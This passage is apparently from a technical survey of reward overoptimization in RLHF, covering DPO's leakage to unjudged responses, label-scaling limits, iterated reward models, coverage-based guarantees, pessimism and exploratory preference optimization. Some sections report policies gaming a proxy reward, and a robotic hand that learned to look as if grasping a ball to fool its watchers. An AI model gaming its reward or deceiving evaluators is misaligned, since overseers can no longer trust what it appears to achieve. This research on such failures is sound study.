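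For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had almost no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. A developer who watches only these standard training statistics may not notice that the policy is getting worse.

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. A prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy considers equally likely. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability. That includes a policy that gives them 50% each, but also one that gives them 1% each and the unjudged third response 98%. The KL term in the full objective would penalise the second policy for moving so far from the reference policy, but DPO's loss depends only on the labelled pairs, so it is the same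 for both policies.

Real datasets have labels for only a tiny share of possible responses, so they leave many such gaps. In a toy experiment with a single labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

### How far a fixed set of labels can go

These experiments used models that are now old and small, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues could not describe with a simple formula how the number of labels limits the improvement, but recent work has made this relationship clearer.

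Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ applies even to a policy that knows every reward. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as their number grows. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move. Ten times as many labels justify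 an increase of about 2.3 in the KL divergence, and going further risks overoptimization.

In this model, judging one response gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalize, so the experiments matter more than the proof. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, which were used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$ ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99). The fit remained good when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but linear or square-root growth in $M$ fitted much worse.

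Aouad and colleagues chose all their pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so their law describes offline RLHF. They leave human labels, actual policy training and choosing pairs based on earlier labels to future work.

### Refitting and updating

When new labels arrive, a team can refit the reward model from scratch, as Stiennon and colleagues did, or update it slightly with each batch, as Asghari and colleagues did. Refitting uses every label again, but each round takes more compute than the last, and the reward model goes out of date between rounds as the policy changes. Incremental updates take less compute and keep the reward model current, but the new labels may gradually overwrite what it learned from the old ones.

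Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same constants, the final gold score is higher by $\beta d\log k$. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the score at a KL divergence of 20 from 1.79 to about 4.3. The best possible score would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This cannot continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

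In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a simulated rater of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the supervised model each round kept positive gold scores beyond that divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

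The best reward models were trained on all the labels collected so far, which is also how Meta trained its reward model for Llama 3. Training on only the latest labels worked less well. A mixture of old and new labels, the same size as one round's data, did slightly better than the latest labels alone but still worse than the full set. The total number of labels therefore seems to have mattered more than their age.

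A better reward model did not always help an overoptimized policy recover. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, policies that had overoptimized in the second round failed to recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero. Wolf and colleagues think the policies' responses had become too uniform for further training to improve. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to the setup in Gao and colleagues' formula, but these experiments don't test the formula fairly, because it assumes short rounds and each round here ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak. Bai and colleagues restarted their policies, which seems sensible given these results. Updating the reward model frequently might instead correct errors before they do lasting harm, but these experiments did not test that.

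A reward model can also change during training without any new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model during PPO, using unlabelled responses from the current policy. Policies trained this way learned faster and scored higher on the true reward than policies trained with a frozen reward model. This is still offline RLHF, because no person judged the new responses. The method can help the reward model apply old judgements to new text, but it can't show whether people would judge that text differently.

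### Errors that fresh labels leave in place

New labels are most useful for correcting reward errors on responses the policy has only recently begun to give. If a reward model overrates length and the policy starts padding its summaries, raters will see the padded summaries and can reject them. The next reward model will then score padding lower.

This works only if the raters notice the padding and dislike it. In Ziegler and colleagues' online runs, labelers kept rewarding copied sentences, so fresh labels reinforced the copying. Christiano and colleagues trained a robotic hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because this convinced the people watching. Gao and colleagues cite the hand as an example of a mismatch between what people choose and what they want. More labels from the same raters would make the reward model better at predicting their mistaken choices.

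Refitting also does not remove the loss from noise. In Gao and colleagues' formula, extra rounds leave the $\alpha$ term, which captures it, unchanged.

Simulated raters hide the difference between what raters choose and what they want, because the model that supplies the labels also grades the results. In the experiments of Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues, whatever the gold model prefers is correct by definition. The riddle is an example of what this can miss. Of the 30,000 responses Gao and colleagues generated, the one the proxy scored highest was about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". By the experiment's measure that is an improvement, and training the next proxy on a new label from this rater would teach it to prefer the pothole answer.

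## What can be guaranteed from a fixed preference dataset?

A team that can't collect more labels can guard against reward errors only by using its existing labels carefully. Theorists have studied how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best one. The gap depends largely on coverage, which is how well the dataset's responses represent those a given policy would produce.

The theory treats a whole response as a single action and usually assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward $r^*$. Because $r^*$ is the reward that explains the raters' choices, the guarantees don't cover errors that arise when raters consistently prefer the wrong thing. Below, $J(\pi)$ is the KL-regularized objective computed with $r^*$, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes it, and the shortfall of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$.

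### Three coverage conditions

Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses that raters compared. If a new policy gives some response 100 times as often as the reference policy did, an error in that response's estimated reward carries 100 times as much weight under the new policy as it did in the data. Coverage conditions therefore limit how many times more likely a response can be under the new policy than under the reference policy.

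Global coverage limits the ratio for every policy that could exist:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

For any response, one such policy always gives that response, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{225}$ possible summaries of 48 tokens, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least that large.

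KL-ball coverage limits the ratio only for policies that stay within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the reference policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ with }\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Single-policy coverage limits it for one policy, usually the best one:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

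This condition requires the data to represent the good policy, but the data can be useless for judging bad ones. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the average ratio over the policy's own responses, $C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, instead of the largest ratio.

For the beach post, the reference policy wrote summary B 20% of the time. A policy that always writes B has a ratio of 5, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=5$. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.5 can write B at most 66% of the time, so $C_{0.5}$ is about 3.3. The best policy in the earlier example wrote B 65% of the time, so its largest ratio is 3.25 and its average ratio is about 2.3. These numbers are close together with two possible responses, but they can differ by many orders of magnitude with real text.

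### DPO without global coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's lack of any penalty on unjudged responses can ruin the policy even if DPO has learned the rewards almost perfectly wherever it has data. They assume that the implicit reward, with the partition function included, has a small average squared error on the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Z(x)}-r^*(x,y)\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$$

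This assumption is generous to DPO, because comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward. Yet if global coverage fails, some policy satisfies the assumption and still has $J=-\infty$.

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 1/2 each and never gives the third. The true rewards of the first two are both 0, so $Z=1$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Now let the implicit reward be $-0.01$ for both, an error of only 0.01. The policy's probability for each is then

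$$\pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=0.5\,e^{-0.01/0.1}\approx0.452$$

The first two responses together have 90.5% of the probability, and the third has the remaining 9.5%. The reference policy never produces the third response, so the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for it is infinite, and so is the KL divergence. Reducing the error to 0.001 would shrink the third response's share to about 1%, but the divergence would still be infinite.

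IPO has the same weakness. Its loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses but not their total, so the policy can assign the remaining probability to the third.

Frozen-reward training avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits, from $-R'$ to $R'$. The best policy for a learned reward $\hat r$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, and zero multiplied by a finite number is still zero. Its KL divergence from the reference policy also has a limit:

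$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}}\Big[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\Big]-\log Z\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}}}\Big[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The second holds because two average scores can differ by at most $2R'$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence can't exceed 20, however wrong the reward model is.

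The two methods therefore have different guarantees:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}})\le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{rlhf}})\le O\big(C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses. If the two errors are equal, the bound for frozen-reward training is never worse, because the policies inside the KL ball are a subset of all policies. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Offsetting a coverage constant ten times as large therefore takes 100 times as many labels.

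Both guarantees concern the same fixed set of human labels. They differ because of the limit on the reward and a KL penalty applied to the policy's own responses.

### How much the counterexample proves

The score of minus infinity comes entirely from the KL penalty, since rewards are bounded in this theory. It also requires a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability, while a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability. If the reference policy gave the third response one time in a billion, the same DPO policy would have a KL divergence of about 1.7 and lose only 0.17 to the penalty. The policy could still be bad, depending on the true reward of a response that nobody has judged. The upper bound for DPO would be too loose to rule this out, because $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would be at least a billion.

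The proof also shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, not that training will produce one. Training starts from the reference policy, and because a network uses the same parameters for all responses, training on one response changes the probabilities of others.

Two synthetic experiments by Song and colleagues show how much DPO's effect on unseen responses depends on whether responses share features. In the first, the reward of each of 100 responses depended on 16 known features, and the training pairs came from only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and training with a separate reward model both lowered the average probability of the preferred responses in those pairs but raised that of the best response. This may explain why DPO can improve a language model even while it makes both responses in its training pairs less likely. The second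 experiment used 500 responses with no shared features and labels for only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information about their rewards.

The guarantee for frozen-reward training also has a gap, because limiting the KL divergence only weakly limits the ratio of probabilities. Suppose a policy gives a response 1% of the time and the reference policy was $e^{100}$ times less likely to give it. If the other probabilities barely change, the KL divergence is only about 1, yet an error on that response could matter $e^{100}$ times as much as it did in the data. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small, but for a real model nobody can check every policy within the KL limit.

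The bound applies to the exact solution of the objective, which PPO only approximates. It also depends on the limit on rewards, because if the third response could receive an unlimited reward, training with a frozen reward model could fail as badly as DPO. In practice, developers often clip or normalize reward scores, which rules this out.

### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

If DPO fails because nothing penalizes the policy outside the labelled pairs, then a penalty on the policy's own responses should help. Song and colleagues add one in a method they call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

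$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

HyPO computes the DPO loss on the labelled pairs. To estimate the KL divergence, it samples new responses from the policy during training and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. These responses need no labels from people or a reward model, so HyPO is still offline RLHF, but with on-policy sampling. If the penalty keeps the divergence below $2R'/\beta$, HyPO has the same kind of guarantee as frozen-reward training and needs only KL-ball coverage. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, the developer has to choose $\lambda$ by trial.

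The researchers trained two sizes of the open language model Pythia on the Reddit summaries, with three runs per method. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

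The reduction in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. After five passes of training over the data, the larger model also drifted less with HyPO than with DPO.

They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. DPO lowered its average score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' responses to the same instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. But only HyPO had a penalty for long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole difference. One pass over the data took 18 hours with HyPO and three hours with DPO.

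HyPO's win rates on summaries were still lower than those other researchers had reported for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalize better, a benefit that coverage alone would not explain.

### Pessimism

A more cautious approach is to discount high reward estimates that rest on little evidence. Suppose one response's estimated reward is 1.0 ± 0.1 and another's is 1.5 ± 2. A method that compares only the estimates picks the second response, while a pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.9 and −0.5, and picks the first.

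Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this helps by splitting the shortfall into parts. Let $\hat J$ be the objective computed with the learned reward $\hat r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes it. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]+\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big)$$

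The last part is never positive, since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward. The middle part is the average amount by which $\hat r$ overestimates the responses of $\hat\pi$. It is dangerous because $\hat\pi$ gives those responses partly due to the overestimate. If $\hat r$ is never higher than the true reward, this part can't be positive either. That leaves the amount by which $\hat r$ underestimates the responses of $\pi$, so the data only has to cover $\pi$.

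In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao applied pessimism to preference data. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the result applies to policies that are simple functions of known features. The guarantees for PPO and DPO depended on the data covering every policy, while the guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm depended only on coverage of the policy it was compared with. The pessimistic algorithm's shortfall against that policy shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. Zhan and colleagues extended the approach to more general reward models the same year, but Song and colleagues note that the resulting algorithm requires too much computation for language models.

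Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee for the KL-regularized objective. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which a vector $\phi(x,y)$ lists for each response. Their algorithm fits the weights to the labels, then chooses the policy with the best estimated objective after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

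$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2c\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad c=O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2}\right)$$

for any policy $\pi$ in the class it searches. Here $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses to a prompt. The vector $\nu$ is a baseline, usually the reference policy's average features. It makes sense to subtract a baseline because comparisons show only differences in reward.

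The matrix $\Sigma$ records which differences the raters have seen. It is $\lambda I$, a small constant times the identity matrix, plus a term for each labelled pair:

$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}$$

The norm $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$ is small in directions where many of the compared responses differ and large in directions where few do. For example, suppose the features are accuracy and length, and the dataset has 100 pairs that differ by one unit in accuracy and not at all in length. With $\lambda=1$, a policy that is half a unit more accurate than the baseline has an uncertainty of $0.5/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.05. A policy that is half a unit longer has an uncertainty of 0.5. Another 300 such pairs would roughly halve the uncertainty about accuracy but not change the uncertainty about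 length.

The factor $c$ grows with the number of features and with the confidence required. It also depends on $B$, the largest size allowed for the weight vector, through $\gamma=1/(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})$, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward gap of $B$. When one response is much better than another, nearly every rater picks it, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 makes $1/\gamma$ about 30 times as large.

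If $\nu$ is the reference policy's average feature vector and $\pi$ is the reference policy, the right-hand side is zero. So within this theory, the trained policy can't be worse than the reference policy, however poor the dataset is.

A version that is easier to use subtracts a penalty, $c\,\|\phi(x,y)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, from each response's estimated reward. A team can then run PPO on the result as usual. The guarantee becomes

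$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2c\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\|\phi(x,y)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first term adds up the uncertainty of individual responses, so deviations in opposite directions no longer cancel. This version therefore does not guarantee a policy at least as good as the reference policy.

### Pessimism for language models

Such uncertainty is hard to calculate for a language model because the model's features change during training. The ordinary KL penalty is no substitute for an uncertainty estimate, because it depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and original probabilities. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, that logarithm is only 6.9. This weakness is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had little more effect than stopping training early.

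Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm with the ratio itself. The average of the ratio over the policy's responses is $C^\pi$, which equals $1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence. A standard inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, shows why this is a suitable penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r-r^*|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r^*|\Big]\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}$$

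The right-hand side bounds the reward model's error on the new policy's responses, given its error on the data. Penalizing $C^\pi$ lowers this bound, so it is a form of pessimism.

Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO, replacing each $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is a probability ratio. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to zero, and then the algebra that lets DPO skip the reward model no longer works. The method also clips large differences between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair.

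For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the KL-regularized optimum can make a response up to $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With the new penalty, the limit is roughly $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 times and 11 times, respectively.

With $n$ labelled pairs and a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable $\beta$ gives

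$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]\lesssim V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. This bound is on true reward without a KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ can be any comparison policy. The only coverage term is for $\pi^*$, so poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the bound.

The guarantee depends on $V_{\max}$, a limit on the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt. In the three-response example, where the third response has a one-in-a-billion reference probability, DPO's implicit reward for that response is $0.1\log(0.095/10^{-9})$, or about 1.8. A limit of $V_{\max}=2$ would allow this policy. Under chi-squared preference optimization, the same policy would have an implicit reward of about 9.5 million for that response, which exceeds the limit. But the loss depends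 only on labelled pairs, so clipping their reward differences has no effect on an unjudged response. The theorem assumes that every candidate policy respects the limit, which may be difficult to enforce for a real language model.

Two other parts of the bound limit its practical use. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 7.4 when the largest reward is 1 but 22,000 when it is 5, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of this factor. According to Huang and colleagues, the exponential comes from the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all the earlier work. The best $\beta$ also depends on the coverage of the best policy, which is not known in advance. With a safe default for $\beta$, the shortfall grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

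Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler change in 2024: add the ordinary supervised loss to DPO's loss, so the model also learns to imitate responses in the data. In the three-response example this removes the leak, because the supervised loss is lowest when the first two responses each have a probability of 50%, which leaves zero probability for the third.

Liu and colleagues also proved a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage, but Huang and colleagues point out that it assumes a convex class of policies. If a convex class contains two policies, it also contains every policy that mixes their response probabilities. A network of fixed size generally can't represent every such mixture, so the proof does not carry over to real language models. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the combined loss can fail to achieve the guarantee, though the supervised term may still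 help in practice.

### Faster rates without pessimism

In the bound for chi-squared preference optimization, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that twice as many can be enough when the goal is the KL-regularized objective. Zhao and colleagues had already reached this rate using pessimism, but the newer proof applies without it, to the plain procedure of fitting a reward model and taking the best policy for it, which is what frozen-reward training tries to do.

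The rate improves because small reward errors do little harm near the optimum. The shortfall of any policy $\hat\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, by the formula used to derive DPO, and it grows roughly with the square of the reward error. In the beach example, the true gap between the rewards is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the reward model estimates the gap as 1.1, the shortfall is 0.0022. If it estimates 1.2, the error doubles and the shortfall nearly quadruples, to 0.0083. The squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so the shortfall does too.

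For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of labelled pairs that guarantees a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ is

$$n\ge\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage constant $C$ measures how well the dataset represents pairs of responses from the reference policy. It is about 1 if that policy wrote the data, but could be enormous for a public dataset that other models wrote.

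Wu and colleagues also obtain the faster rate without assuming that responses have hidden rewards, so their result still holds if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average once the KL penalties are included. Huang and colleagues had proved that, without KL regularization, single-policy coverage is not enough to find such a policy. The two results are compatible because the KL terms keep the probabilities in any possible solution within a fixed ratio of those in the reference policy.

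That ratio can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, so the bound depends heavily on $\beta$. The factor in front of the last fraction is about 120 when $\beta=1$ and about 79 billion when $\beta=0.1$, far more than the million or so comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. A smaller $\beta$ also brings the regularized objective closer to plain human reward, so the guarantee is weakest where the policy is least constrained in maximizing that reward.

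## What can be guaranteed when labels arrive during training?

The guarantees for fixed data depend on how well the dataset covers good responses. A team that can still collect labels can improve this coverage by showing raters responses the dataset lacks. Theorists of online RLHF therefore study which responses to show and how many labels it takes to learn a policy close to the best one.

### Rounds, regret and exploration

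In this theory, training is a long series of rounds. In each round the learner receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a rater picks the better one. The learner adds this label to its data and updates its policy before the next round. As with fixed data, most proofs assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The definitions of $J$ and $\pi^*$ are also unchanged.

Because the policy keeps changing, theorists assess the whole series of policies. The regret after $T$ rounds adds up their shortfalls:

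$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)$$

A policy that stayed 0.1 short of the best one for a million rounds would have a regret of 100,000. Ignoring constants, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ would be about 1,000 after the same number of rounds, an average shortfall of 0.001 per round. Regret that grows like $\log T$ would be about 14.

A learner that always shows the response with the highest estimated reward can miss better ones. Suppose its estimate is 1.0 ± 0.1 for a familiar summary and 0.8 ± 1 for an unfamiliar one. It will keep showing the familiar summary and never collect labels on the other. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends of the ranges, 1.1 and 1.8, and shows the unfamiliar summary. If that summary is good, the learner has found an improvement. If it is bad, the learner will show a few poor responses before the labels lower the estimate.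 Pessimism suits fixed data because no later label can correct a mistake.

Comparisons add a difficulty because a label only gives information about the difference between two responses. The learner has to choose a pair that is useful to compare, and two unfamiliar responses may not be.

### One policy to exploit, one to explore

Xiong and colleagues use a different policy to generate each response in a pair. The main policy is the best policy for a reward model fitted to all the labels so far, with no allowance for uncertainty. The other policy, called the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparison informative. The guarantee counts only the main policy's shortfall, so the enhancer's responses may be poor.

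The algorithm measures uncertainty as in their method for fixed data, using $d$ known features $\phi(x,y)$ and a matrix $\Sigma_t$ of the feature differences that raters have seen so far. For a batch of $m$ prompts, the enhancer is the policy $\pi'$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\phi(x_i,\pi')-\phi(x_i,\pi_t)\big\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the main policy. The enhancer may not move so far from the main policy that the KL cost exceeds the uncertainty, suitably scaled. As the uncertainty shrinks, this limit pulls the two policies together.

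In the earlier example, raters had seen many pairs that differed in accuracy but none that differed in length, so the enhancer would write longer summaries. After 100 comparisons between summaries half a unit apart in length, the uncertainty about length would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1.

Exploration of this kind runs out of things to learn. If feature differences have a size of at most 1 and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty of a new comparison can exceed a threshold $u$ at most

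$$\frac{3d}{\log(1+u^2)}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\log(1+u^2)}\Big)$$

times. With 10 features and a threshold of 0.5, that is 228 times, however many comparisons the raters make.

From this, Xiong and colleagues prove that about $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for at least one of the main policies to be within roughly $\epsilon$ of the best. Picking out that policy then requires a validation set. The result needs no starting dataset. But $\gamma$ is again the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward gap allowed, so raising the limit on the size of the reward weights from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels by about 875.

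When a team already has a diverse dataset, the enhancer can be the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues consider such a dataset realistic, since Meta combined about 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million of its own for Llama 2. New labels still help because the main policy approaches the best policy, so the new pairs cover the responses that matter most.

For a neural network, nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty, so developers instead take the second response from another training checkpoint, sample it at a different temperature (a setting for how random the output is), or pick the best of several attempts. These methods make the two responses differ, but they don't measure what raters have yet to judge, so the proof does not cover them.

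### Exploratory preference optimization

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids the uncertainty formula. The algorithm modifies online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy, adds the new label to the data, and minimizes the DPO loss on all the labels so far. Xie and colleagues call online DPO's exploration passive because the learner finds unfamiliar responses only by chance.

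Suppose the reference policy writes summary A almost every time and summary B one time in a million. A's reward is 0, B's is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The best policy writes B 99.8% of the time, and the reference policy falls 0.31 short of it. But training starts from the reference policy, so B takes about half a million comparisons, on average, to appear. Until then, every label compares A with A and contains no information about B.

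Xie and colleagues prove that such cases can defeat online DPO. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy with two possible responses. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO then produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 short of the best. When $\beta=0.01$, this lasts about 134,000 rounds. On-policy sampling does not prevent this failure, because the policy has to write a good response before anyone can reward that response.

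Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round it takes one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The next policy minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;i)$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;i)$ is the usual DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The new term is smallest when the policy gives little probability to responses that the reference policy already writes. In the example, the DPO loss is the same for every policy as long as all the pairs are A against A, so the new term decides, and the next policy shifts towards B. A rater then compares B with A. If B loses, the DPO loss soon outweighs the new term and the policy goes back to A.

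This amounts to optimism, although XPO never estimates a reward directly. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in DPO's formula for the reward is the highest value of the objective any policy can reach on the prompt. If the reward of a familiar response is known, lowering its probability means assuming a higher value for this term, and so a higher reward for some other response.

With suitable $\alpha$, the best of the policies that XPO produces satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

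$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2T}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the implicit rewards in the class of policies $\Pi$, which must contain the best policy. The coverage constant no longer depends on the reference policy:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

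This is the coverage that the best possible data source $\mu$ would provide. In the example, the reference policy's coverage constant is a million, but a source that produced A and B equally often would have a constant of 2.

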